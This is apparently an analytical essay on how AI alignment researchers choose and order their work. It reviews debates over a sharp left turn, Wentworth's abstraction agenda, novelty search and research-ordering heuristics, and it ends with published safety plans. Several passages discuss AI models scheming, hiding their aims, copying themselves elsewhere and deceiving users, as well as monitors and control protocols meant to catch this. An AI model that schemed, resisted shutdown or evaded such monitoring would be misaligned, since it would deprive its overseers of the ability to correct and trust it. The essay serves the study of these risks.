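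Christiano is right that the idea of a sharp left turn came from an analogy and a theory of intelligence. Soares had not shown in detail that it would defeat any particular proposal. But the idea could still be true, and Wentworth's worry about flaws that nobody has imagined still applies to Christiano's method, because a proposal can survive every counterexample its inventors think of and still have a flaw they missed.

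Soares thinks Christiano relies too much on present training methods, but *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticises Christiano's later work on "heuristic arguments" as too remote from them. According to the essay, this work amounts to trying to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs. The essay points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, intuition and crude fixes, and predicts that progress in alignment will too.

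### How likely is a sharp left turn?

Other researchers accepted that their plans did not deal with a sharp left turn, but thought one was unlikely. Rohin Shah said he was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he expected. He added that he was not ignoring a sharp left turn on the grounds that it would be hopeless. He would want to know if it were likely, and he had found it hard to understand why Soares was so sure of it.

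Richard Ngo shared Soares's worry but was less confident, giving Soares's view a probability of roughly 20 per cent. Soares had said he could already see why the clever ideas people were counting on would fail. Ngo answered that the ideas that change everything are usually ones nobody has considered yet.

Ngo's estimate does little to justify how researchers were dividing their time. A one-in-five chance of a disaster that most agendas do not address seems to deserve more than a handful of people. Keeping the effort small would be reasonable only if extra people could do nothing useful, or if the other four-fifths of cases contained dangers that were just as bad and easier to prevent.

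### Evidence from recent models

Soares wrote in advance about what would and would not change his mind. He was not reassured that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, because he expected models to improve on such measures before the sharp left turn. A better theoretical understanding of intelligence could persuade him otherwise. So could systems that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not say which levels and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them. He admitted it was inconvenient that, on his view, most of the advance evidence was already in, so people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably stay sceptical until it was too late.

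None of the advances that took AI systems past expert baselines by 2026 was a sharp left turn as Soares defines it, because that requires a system able to threaten the world more or less alone. The progress has been uneven and spread over several years, which is some evidence against the idea that broad competence arrives all at once. However, Soares never said that the turn would come when systems reached expert level on bounded tasks, so he can consistently reply that the threshold is higher.

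Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly support Soares's argument that new capabilities need not come only from adjustments during training. OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, showed that a model can do better by using more computation on a question, with no further change to its weights. But developers had trained these models to reason in this way, so the gains also depended on training.

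In a discussion of the o-series, one commenter expected that people could redirect such a system by changing its instructions or whatever evaluates its answers. Shah agreed about systems in the near future. He said that if this remained true up to superintelligence, alignment would turn out not to have been a problem, which he found plausible. Soares disputes that it will remain true that far.

Good behaviour in current models is therefore weak evidence on the question. Suppose someone starts with Ngo's 20 per cent as their probability that Soares is right. They think well-behaved models are 90 per cent likely at this stage if he is right and 95 per cent likely if he is wrong. Seeing such models should lower their estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.76), or about 19 per cent. Someone who thinks Soares's view makes good behaviour much less likely at this stage should lower it further, but Soares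 rejects that reading of his view.

Bad behaviour does not clearly support Soares either, because a model that deceives its users may have had faulty training, which many of his critics also expect. A better test would check whether a trained habit, such as accepting shutdown, lasts when a model becomes much more capable in situations unlike those used in training. If the habit usually broke down while the new ability held up, that would be a small version of what Soares predicts. If the habit survived, his critics would have some support, though he could still say the system was not yet capable enough.

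### The streetlight argument

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, Wentworth judged the field much more harshly than he had in 2022. The essay begins with the story of a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on a paradigm and then progress much faster, but he now considered that hope "basically dead". He thought a paradigm of sorts had begun to form around problems that were easy to work on rather than the ones that mattered most.

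He attributes this mainly to selection. People who attack the hard part usually produce few results, so they become discouraged, lose their funding or turn to something easier. People who choose tractable problems publish results, which bring them money, jobs and students. Newcomers then learn what alignment research is from the people who have stayed.

Alignment research can drift toward easier problems without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between the hard part and easier problems. After a year, one in ten of those on the hard part and half of the others have results, and only people with results get more funding. That leaves five people on the hard part and 25 on easier problems. If the next 100 newcomers divide in the same proportions as those who remain, about 17 will try the hard part. At the same success rates, about two of those 17 will still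 be funded a year later, compared with about 42 of the 83 who chose easier problems.

But the figures would be the same if the easier problems were the important ones. Selection can explain why researchers work on easier problems, but it cannot show that the important ones are elsewhere. Wentworth needs a separate argument about what the hard part is, and Christiano, Shah and Ngo had all questioned Soares's version of that argument.

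Other critics have pointed to incentives. One commenter on Soares's post thought a class of experts was forming who seemed committed to believing their own work was valuable and tractable. Another argument is that interpretability and research on making models obedient help companies build better products, so these areas would attract money whether or not they reduced the risk. That is a good reason to examine their theories of change carefully, but a profitable technique can also make AI safer.

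To fix this, Wentworth wants to recruit different people, with roughly the technical depth of a postdoctoral physicist. He says that physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see ways to start on them when others see none. He also named ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, as one of the few places where research was going in the right direction.

One of ILIAD's organisers was flattered but uneasy at being drawn into what looked like a culture war. The organiser shared some of Wentworth's concerns but thought it silly to dismiss most of the field. They were excited by sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into more readable parts, and thought research on debate between AI systems was vitally important. They also thought that demonstrations of alarming behaviour might not be deep science but probably had much more influence on policy.

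A commenter who described themselves as an outsider questioned the faith in physicists. Physicists may succeed because experiments show which theories are wrong, and alignment theorists have no such check. Where physics lacks experiments, as in string theory, physicists have argued for decades about whether an elegant theory is worth pursuing. The commenter was sometimes tempted to say that the theorists are the ones searching under the streetlight, because they study simplified models that are mathematically convenient and take little account of how developers build AI. They did not fully endorse this criticism, and exempted some theoretical work.

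Another researcher replied that theory is hard to avoid even for people who study only current models. Detecting deception inside a model requires knowing what deception looks like there. A pattern of activity that appears when the model deceives people may also appear when it is only representing deception by someone else. The researcher agreed that alignment needs reliable feedback, but thought that working directly on today's models would not remove the need to decide what to look for.

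## Can planning get in the way of technical work?

Researchers have to decide what to look for, but they can decide badly or spend so long deciding that they get little else done. Complaints about planning in alignment mix three worries: that people write plans instead of doing the work, that they commit themselves to steps that turn out to be wrong, and that they turn down work because nobody can say in advance what it is for. Addressing one worry can make another worse. For example, a plan that assigns every task is more likely to lead to actual work, but it also commits people more firmly to its steps.

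### Plans that nobody carries out

In the comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth says that one of the most common ways he sees people achieve nothing is by making a plan for a "we" that will never follow it, then taking political-looking actions that promote the plan symbolically. They plan as though they controlled other people's choices.

His remedy is to check every action that the plan puts under the planner's control and keep only those the planner could take alone. The plan can still include other people if they do what they would predictably do anyway. For example, Wentworth might write a paper on his theory in the hope that some specialists in complex systems will develop it. This plan passes because he can write the paper himself and academics do get drawn into interesting problems. A plan that relies on the big AI companies suddenly learning to cooperate does not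 pass.

This is good advice for an individual, but a company can direct the work of hundreds of people, so its plans are more than wishes. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another MIRI researcher, wanted AI companies to do more planning in public. According to a post that their colleague Rob wrote up for them, they disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they described as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had made it public. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, with branches for crucial questions that were still open.

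Wentworth expects less of such documents, because he thinks large organisations mostly follow whatever ideas are in fashion. If he is right, a company's plan is poor evidence of what the company will do. The plan would still give outsiders something to criticise and to compare with the company's later conduct.

### Steps that turn out to be wrong

Following a plan can also do more damage than ignoring it. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes a conversation about how large groups get big things done. One person thinks the only way is to split the problem into parts that teams can handle almost independently. The other replies that nobody knows the right split at the start, and that managers will press everyone to act as if the first guess were correct.

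In one example, a team is making a pile of rocks and another team is testing widgets. The teams consult each other only about office space. The widget testers decide to pay someone to take all the rocks away. They also want a machine that will shake the whole building. Their manager approves both ideas, since neither takes up office space.

Wentworth concludes that the problem itself determines how it divides, and that researchers have to study it to find out. He thinks many interpretability researchers skip this work and decide that single neurons, or directions in a network's internal activity, are the units that carry concepts. They then find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. He blames the choice of unit, while others conclude that networks are hopelessly messy.

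A large project has to divide its work before it has found the natural divisions, so it starts with a guess. Once jobs and budgets depend on that split, people may stop treating it as a guess, and the organisation may cling to it, like the project Bostrom imagined.

### Work whose use nobody can foresee

The best-known evidence for the third worry comes from computer simulations. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, select some, and make altered copies of those to form the next batch. These programs usually select the candidates that score best on a measure of progress towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley argue that such a measure can lead the search into a dead end, because the steps needed to reach the goal may look like steps away from it. They compare this to a finger trap, which tightens when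 you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together.

In their main experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time. One version of the program rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal in a straight line. Another ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. It scored the novelty of a robot's final position *x* as the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones:

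ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

A third version selected robots at random, to check that the search for novelty was more than a random search. All three versions used the same algorithm with the same settings, and each run could try up to 250,000 robots.

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
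| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

Searching for novelty took an average of 18,274 trials to solve the medium maze, while searching for the goal took 56,334. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, and a robot had to travel a long way in the wrong direction to reach it. In that maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random.

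A funder who supports only projects with a visible route to safe AI is a little like the program that rewarded closeness to the goal. If the real route first leads away from the goal, the funder will reject every project that takes it. Measuring distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line would have worked in the maze, but it would have required a map, and Lehman and Stanley point out that for ambitious goals the intermediate steps may be impossible to identify beforehand.

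The result may not carry over to alignment, for several reasons. The successful novelty runs on the hard maze took 35,109 trials on average. If a thousand researchers each finished two projects a year, they would need more than 17 years to make that many attempts. The figure is only a rough guide, because a research project is not much like one robot's trip through a maze, but a field that may have a decade or less cannot rely on trying everything. The failed robots also did no harm, whereas some failed alignment projects could make AI more powerful. Finally, alignment researchers have no equivalent of the program's check, which tested whether each robot had reached the goal and stopped the search when one had.

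The bottom row of the table is perhaps the most important for research. With two walls removed, a robot could always do something new by wandering outside in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Rewarding novelty helped when the surroundings limited how many new things a robot could do. Alignment has few such limits, since a researcher can always produce new concepts, toy models and measurements. However, rewarding closeness did no better without the walls, and Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is "not a panacea".

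*Exploit or Explore?* is closer to real research. It studies how scientific labs divide their resources among projects, and estimates by simulation that the labs' output and citations would have been substantially lower if they had not explored. But these labs explored to learn where their resources would do most good, so the finding supports plans that set aside some effort for learning, not ignoring the goal.

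### Wentworth's answer: plans as predictions

Wentworth proposes a different use for plans in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022). A teenager who wants to be a doctor can treat the obvious plan (college, medical school, residency) as a target and work to make each step happen. This works because thousands of people have followed the same route, so the steps are well known.

He contrasts this with someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, a device that strengthens a signal using solid material instead of a vacuum tube. Nobody had built one. The existing theories did not work, and the first concrete plans failed because of hidden assumptions that were not obvious. Almost the only safe prediction was that there would be surprises, so anyone who followed a fixed list of steps would probably have worked on the wrong things.

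Wentworth would have looked for *robust bottlenecks*, sub-problems that block many different plans. In 1940, he says, he would have:

- made sure he could build prototypes quickly, including from strange materials
- found ways to see the electric fields, charge densities and conductivity inside them
- taken each odd result and worked out exactly which variables he had to control to reproduce it
- looked for patterns among the results, and for models that explained many of them at once

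None of this depends on knowing which material will work. Wentworth thinks it might have drawn attention to very pure silicon, the small impurities that change how silicon conducts, and the surfaces where different materials meet, all of which turned out to be essential.

Under this approach, a researcher still has to write plans, preferably several, to find the sub-problems they share. The "mainline" plan, if there is one, is only the researcher's best guess about how things will go, and the effort goes into the common bottleneck. When a surprise ruins the mainline plan, the work should still have been worth doing, because a problem that blocks many known plans probably blocks some that nobody has thought of.

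Even a student who plans to become a doctor might gain from choosing a more widely useful degree than pre-med. They could still apply to medical school, and would be much better off if they failed the entrance exam or lost interest in medicine.

This largely addresses the worry about wrong steps, but it helps less with work whose use nobody can foresee. Better instruments would have helped almost any amplifier project, but the researcher would still spend no time on an unusual line of research that appears in none of their plans.

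The amplifier is also a convenient example, because Wentworth already knew the outcome when he listed what he would have done. One reader who admired the post found it a bit vague and wanted more examples.

The argument also depends on how someone draws up the list of plans. A sub-problem that blocks eight plans out of ten may look like a robust bottleneck only because the eight share a mistaken assumption, which can happen when one person with one theory of intelligence thought of all ten. Soares's hundred agendas had the same weakness.

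### "The Plan", 2021 to 2025

Wentworth has reported on his plan almost every year, so readers can check how the advice worked for him. *The Plan*, from late 2021, had two serious steps. He would first sort out the basic confusions about agency (what it means for a system to have goals and a picture of the world), then help to build an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although his median guess was that human-level AI would arrive in only 10 to 15 years.

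He did not think researchers could get there by gradually improving present systems, any more than they could reach the moon by extending the range of gliders. Without knowing what they were aiming for, they could not tell whether a change had brought them closer.

Wentworth chose abstraction as the bottleneck to work on. An abstraction is a summary that keeps what is useful about a thing and drops the rest, and he thinks some abstractions are *natural*, meaning that very different minds would arrive at them. His standard example is a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time the only things that help a human or a superintelligence predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. If concepts such as "tree" or "human" are natural in the same way, people might be able to find them inside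 a neural network and check what they mean there.

He argues that many kinds of questions depend on this. Researchers need it to translate a network's concepts into human ones without missing anything important. They also need it to say with confidence that a trained network contains no agent with its own goals. Even deciding whether a bacterium has copied itself requires an account of what makes one thing a copy of another when no two bacteria are identical atom for atom.

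Until 2022, Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, because he was not convinced it was one coherent concept. Yudkowsky then changed Wentworth's mind. As Wentworth understood the argument, people want AI to be correctable, so anyone who tries to express human values in mathematics will have to express corrigibility in the process.

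In October 2022 he wrote that corrigibility was probably a better target than human values, if it proved coherent. By December he was more cautious, writing that human values remained the long-term target, that corrigibility was worth considering for the first superhuman systems, and that experiments would be needed to find out which targets could be expressed in an AI's own concepts.

His daily work was still studying abstraction, though he cared slightly less about what kind of mathematical object human values are and slightly more about how minds pursue them. By 2023 the plan was to understand abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably, find a good target among the AI's own concepts, and then redirect the AI's internal search towards it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps that plan.

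**What he reports.** The main theoretical result is the *natural latent*. Roughly, this is a quantity that someone could work out from any of many separate parts of a system, and that accounts for everything those parts reveal about one another. The energy of a gas is an example, because a small sample of the gas is enough to estimate it. Wentworth thinks natural latents are arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far. His forecasts have done less well:

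| What Wentworth expected | What he later reported |
|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated worlds by mid-2022 | It basically didn't happen. An attempt on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, failed, though a more limited test on an image network went well |
| About three years for the core theory and five more to make it work in practice (his private estimate in 2021) | At the end of 2025 the next theoretical step was "wide open" |
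| A shared paradigm for the field within about five years | He had largely given up on this by the end of 2024 |
| A better than even chance of success | Below 50 per cent by the end of 2024 |

He had noted in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that the theory was advancing faster than he expected and its application more slowly, which can mean that a theory is losing touch with reality. At the time the gap was too small to worry him. In late 2023 he and his collaborator David Lorell tried to apply the theory quickly by building an image editor that would let people change a picture through natural concepts. They took the easiest option at each step. After three or four months the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little from the failure.

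One commenter on the 2025 update agreed that abstraction was the most robust bottleneck but saw little progress given how close Wentworth had said he was. In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell had estimated that they would need to become three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. The commenter thought the pair were jumping from a few examples to a completely general theory, and suggested studying particular words and concepts in detail first. The commenter also ranked Wentworth among the best thinkers on the philosophy of alignment, and admitted to not having followed the work closely since mid-2024.

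Another commenter doubted that a single theory existed, and compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy.

### Is the bottleneck robust, or just insulated from evidence?

Wentworth counts his research's survival through a change of target as evidence for his method. Research on a robust bottleneck would survive such a change, but so would a project that its author had no intention of giving up, so survival alone cannot distinguish the two.

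The change of target was also a mild test. Wentworth took corrigibility seriously because its mathematical problems were already part of the problem of human values, so it is not surprising that both targets needed the same groundwork. A very different plan, such as one that relies on AI control, would be a harder test. The 2025 update calls abstraction the most robust bottleneck for plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed", and Wentworth thinks several popular plans that do not need abstraction are doomed. He may be right, but somebody who thinks those plans are viable will find abstraction a less robust bottleneck than he does.

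Wentworth also offers some outside evidence, saying that Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, another alignment theorist, had both converged on roughly his problem by early 2022. This is a sensible test, since people with different agendas should keep running into a bottleneck if it is real, but three people who read and talk to one another are a small sample. When a reader asked which part of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant hadn't published much on the topic yet.

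He has responded to evidence. He made forecasts with dates, reported the ones that failed, lowered his odds and abandoned projects. But he has not changed his choice of problem since 2021, and the missed forecasts are weak evidence against that choice, because a problem can be both unavoidable and very hard. The strongest evidence against it would be for someone to do something he thinks requires a better understanding of abstraction, without having that understanding. For example, if interpretability researchers learned by trial and error to translate a network's concepts reliably, and their methods kept working on new kinds of network, then understanding abstraction would not have been the bottleneck.

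### Which step to do first

A researcher who has chosen a sub-problem still has to decide what to work on first. Steinhardt (2018), a machine-learning researcher, discusses this in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He used to start with the easy parts of a project. Often he then reached the hard part, found a fundamental obstacle and had to throw away the whole design, including the parts he had finished.

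Steinhardt's rule is to do first whatever gives the most information for the time it takes. This is not always the hardest part, because a part can be hard in different ways. A long calculation of a familiar kind takes days but will probably succeed, while a short task of an unfamiliar kind might fail within hours. It is better to find out whether the short task fails before spending days on the calculation.

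The rule has an exact form in a simple case. Suppose that a project has several steps that must all succeed, that their chances of success are independent, and that the researcher learns whether a step has worked only at the end of it and stops at the first failure. Step A costs *c*<sub>A</sub> and succeeds with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, and likewise for step B. If A comes first, the researcher always pays for A but pays for B only if A succeeds. The expected costs of the two orders are:

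- A first: *c*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub>
- B first: *c*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>*c*<sub>A</sub>

A should come first if *c*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub> < *c*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>*c*<sub>A</sub>. Collecting the terms gives *c*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) < *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>), and dividing both sides by *c*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub> gives:

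(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)/*c*<sub>A</sub> > (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/*c*<sub>B</sub>

So the step with the higher chance of failure per unit of cost goes first. In this simple case, there is no need to compare every possible order when there are more than two steps, though Steinhardt worried that there would be. Swapping two neighbouring steps changes neither the cost of the steps before them nor the chance of reaching the steps after them. The inequality therefore gives the better order for each pair of neighbours, and the order with the lowest expected cost runs from the highest value of (1 − *p*)/*c* to the lowest.

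The group that wants a probe to distinguish a model's lies from its honest mistakes might need one month to test whether a probe can do this on a few hand-checked answers, with a 50 per cent chance of success. It might need another six months to build a large, reliable collection of lies and mistakes, with an 80 per cent chance. Each step's score is its chance of failure divided by its length in months, which gives 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 for the short step and 0.2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.03 for the long one. Doing the short step first takes 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.0 months on average, while the reverse order takes 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 months. The chance of overall success is 40 per cent either way, so a group that tried a series of such projects would average 10 months per success in the better order and 17 in the worse.

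Steinhardt's calculation counts finished work as wasted if the project later fails, and Wentworth's advice helps here. Suppose the collection of lies and mistakes would be just as useful to another project. If the group builds it first, there is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent chance that it succeeds and the probe then fails, leaving six months of reusable work. This saves 2.4 months on average, reducing the net expected time for the worse order from 6.8 months to 4.4. The short step should still come first, but the order matters much less when the long step is useful to several projects.

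Which task to do first also depends on when failures show up. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40 per cent chance. If failures appear only at the end of a task, the easy one should come first, because that order saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, against 0.6 × 30 = 18 for the reverse. If tasks are equally likely to fail at any moment, the score becomes ln(1/*p*)/*c*, where *p* is the chance of success and *c* is the time in hours. The hard task then scores about 0.23 and the easy one 0.21, so the hard one should come first. Steinhardt says that both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong and that he made up the numbers.

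More often, he recommends changing the steps. He says a researcher should begin a long task by "de-risking" it, which means looking for a quick way to find out whether it is feasible. Someone who needs a huge dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Someone building a system with one difficult component can fake that component, for instance by supplying the right answers, and see whether the rest works even then. In theoretical work, a counterexample serves the same purpose, as in ARC's method.

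This matters for alignment because following the ordering rule alone does not lead researchers to the hard part. Suppose the hard part would take ten years with a 10 per cent chance of success, and a routine part would take one year with a 90 per cent chance. The hard part scores 0.09 a year and the routine part 0.1, so the routine part goes first. If a six-month study has a 60 per cent chance of exposing a fatal obstacle in the hard part, and never reports one that isn't there, it scores 1.2 a year. Doing it first cuts the expected time for the whole project from 10 years to 4.5. If no such study exists, a researcher following the rule could work on easier things for years, which is what Wentworth accuses the field of doing.

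Quick tests also have to test the right thing. Steinhardt warns that researchers learn little from a failed experiment alone. If an approach has three steps and ten ways of doing each, there are a thousand versions of it, and one failure rules out only one version. He therefore asks why something failed and tries to show that the whole approach cannot work, which takes an argument and not just a loss of enthusiasm. Wentworth and Lorell took a shortcut at every stage of their image editor, so when it failed they could not easily tell whether the theory or one of the shortcuts was at fault.

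There is little evidence that the method makes people more productive. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average, but he made other changes at the same time. The rule also assumes that the researcher can list the steps and would recognise a failure. That is reasonable for the probe project, but there is no agreed list of steps for alignment as a whole.

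## What do published alignment plans tell researchers to work on?

People have written their own lists in the absence of an agreed one. But at the start of 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* that detailed public plans were missing. He found it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company, and he thought it was becoming irresponsible to carry on without a clear plan. He welcomed the companies' published policies on which safeguards they would add as their models improved, but found them too general. He wanted companies to publish everything except real secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could look for flaws.

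### A plan for two or three years

Hobbhahn wrote his own attempt at a plan for an imaginary company that believes that by 2027 it will build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The company will carry out whatever plan he gives it, as long as the plan delays it by no more than three months. He assumes that nobody will stop racing to build AGI, that no treaty or major law will arrive in time, and that researchers will have better versions of today's tools but no breakthroughs.

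He settles for two minimum goals because there is so little time. The company must keep its most capable model from being stolen or copying itself elsewhere. It must also ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not successfully *scheming*, which means hiding its real aims from the people who use it.

Most of his research tasks depend on a convenient feature of current models, which is that they do much of their reasoning in written text, called a chain of thought. If people can read that text and it reflects the real reasons for what the model does, Hobbhahn would rely mainly on monitoring the reasoning and the actions. If not, he would rely mainly on AI control, which does not depend on trusting the model. In each case the other method is the backup. The projects he wants include:

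- building hundreds of tests of whether a model's written reasoning is honest about its causes
- finding out whether punishing a model for scheming removes the behaviour or teaches the model to hide it
- searching 100 million real responses for signs of scheming
- measuring whether different kinds of monitor miss the same things

He puts interpretability and scalable oversight in his second layer of priorities because he thinks that working out the fundamentals first is too risky with two or three years left. An agenda like Wentworth's has little place in such a plan.

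Hobbhahn also wrote down what would change his mind. If heavy training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, made the model's reasoning unreadable, he would want the company to announce this at once and researchers to try to decode the new language. OpenAI has since found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. This is a milder problem, since monitoring may still be possible, but by Hobbhahn's reasoning it is a good reason to move effort from monitoring towards control.

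He called the plan a "throw the kitchen sink at the problem" approach and pointed out an inconsistency in it. To keep models' reasoning readable, he wants companies to accept up to double the running costs in ordinary use and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high. But a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay that.

One reader thought the plan included too little on alignment itself, since control works only until it fails, and a company in a race might keep using a model it had caught scheming. Another broadly liked the plan but objected to the claim that leaving out any part of the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. Taken literally, this means that a company with readable reasoning and good monitoring would probably fail because it lacked a backup. The reader could not see how anyone could believe that and still expect the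 full plan to work.

The main objection was to the plan's assumption that governments would not act in time. A commenter called the assumption reasonable but pointed out that it excludes a lot of useful work, such as explaining misalignment to senior officials, drafting proposals for a government that suddenly became worried, or working out what the other companies should do if one of them pulled far ahead. The commenter thought American policy was too unpredictable to rule out government action, citing how quickly the government's interest in AI had grown after ChatGPT.

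Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write out a plan that relied mainly on governance. Writing his own had been a good exercise in setting priorities, and he thought such a plan might do the same for governance. He did not defend his assumption, and perhaps did not need to, since he had chosen it to see what companies could do in a bad case. But it does affect which technical work comes first. His tasks include demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, but they would be near the top of the list if the aim were to persuade a government.

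Later in January 2025 Josh Clymer of Redwood Research published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, which is also written from the perspective of an imaginary company, Magma. Until AI begins to speed up AI development substantially, Magma keeps up with its rivals and spends most of its safety effort on preparation, such as improving security, warning others about the risks and getting ready to use AI for safety research. It hopes for one of three outcomes: AI systems that can safely take over from its human researchers, a long coordinated pause, or its own withdrawal from the race.

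### Google DeepMind and the assumption of continuity

Real companies have to plan for more than one scenario. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach and the assumptions behind it. Its first author, Rohin Shah, had disagreed with Soares about the sharp left turn.

The paper treats it as plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so it favours "anytime" techniques, which a company could quickly add to its current training methods. It also sees no barrier that would stop AI at human level, so human overseers will need help from AI systems.

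The most important assumption is *approximate continuity*, which means that general capabilities will not jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because automated research might make the inputs grow quickly. If the assumption holds, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models, correct mistakes, and postpone work on much more powerful systems.

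Soares denies this, arguing that after a sharp left turn, tests on earlier generations would reveal little about the system that mattered. The paper concedes that if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to replacing all human economic work, a major unforeseen problem would be very likely. So this plan also has a fairly clear condition for revision, which is a large jump in capability out of proportion to the inputs.

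The research tasks form two lines of defence. In the first, researchers try to train an aligned model. This requires "amplified oversight" (largely another name for scalable oversight), in which, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. Researchers also need to find the unusual situations in which a trained model misbehaves and add them to its training. The second line is for when training fails. Researchers treat the model like an untrustworthy employee and limit what it can access. They also screen its actions with a monitor that uses little compute, which passes suspicious ones to a more capable monitor.

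Interpretability would strengthen both lines, but according to the paper, its most useful applications are not yet possible and it still needs basic science.

This may be a poor ranking of priorities for the whole field, because Shah and colleagues chose the areas that matter most to a company at the frontier. They exclude risks specific to superintelligence and harms that arise from interactions among many people, institutions and AI systems. They recommend research that may take longer to produce results, such as agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) and formal methods, but as an addition to a company's main approach. They also consider governance at least as important as the technical work.

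### Plans that ask governments for time

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the sort of plan that Hobbhahn's critic had wanted. *AI 2040*, which announced "Plan A" in July 2026, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the two countries would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts and use these to work on alignment.

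The two governments have limited time. Astral Codex Ten names the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, and mentions that the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years. Hidden chips are the next risk. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of all chips and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to become dangerous. If inspectors found only 95 per cent, a secret project could have more than three times as many chips, and researchers would presumably have less time. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide.

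Under the deal, researchers would have the unusual task of building technology that lets each country check what the other's data centres are doing without having to trust it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that this would take one or two years. During the pause, safety would depend mainly on control, because researchers would have to get useful work out of systems they could not yet trust. They would also study deliberately misaligned models under strict containment. Eventually they might replace present systems with more mathematical ones that they could prove things about. Hobbhahn considered this slow, fundamental work too risky a bet.

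Plan A also calls for AI companies to open their research to one another and the public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the reason in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would also spread better algorithms, which could help a secret project. Plan A calls for openness despite this risk and is designed to get most of its progress from larger training runs, which are probably easier to inspect than ideas.

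*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that trying to follow the plan would fail on its own terms and destroy things the reviewer cares about. An obvious weakness is that the plan's writers tried hard to make China's behaviour believable but simply assumed wisdom and foresight on the American side of the bargain. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls the plan only the least bad one he knows of.

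Other plans that depend on governments lead to different tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, which Soares headed in 2022, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China should restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Some researchers would then have to stop their current work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what would happen if the American government took over AGI development. Its first priority is to keep assessing whether the project is on track to control systems smarter than people, and it says the project should be able to turn back if not. Karnofsky's question about the difficulty of alignment would then need permanent staff.

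### When a plan becomes a requirement

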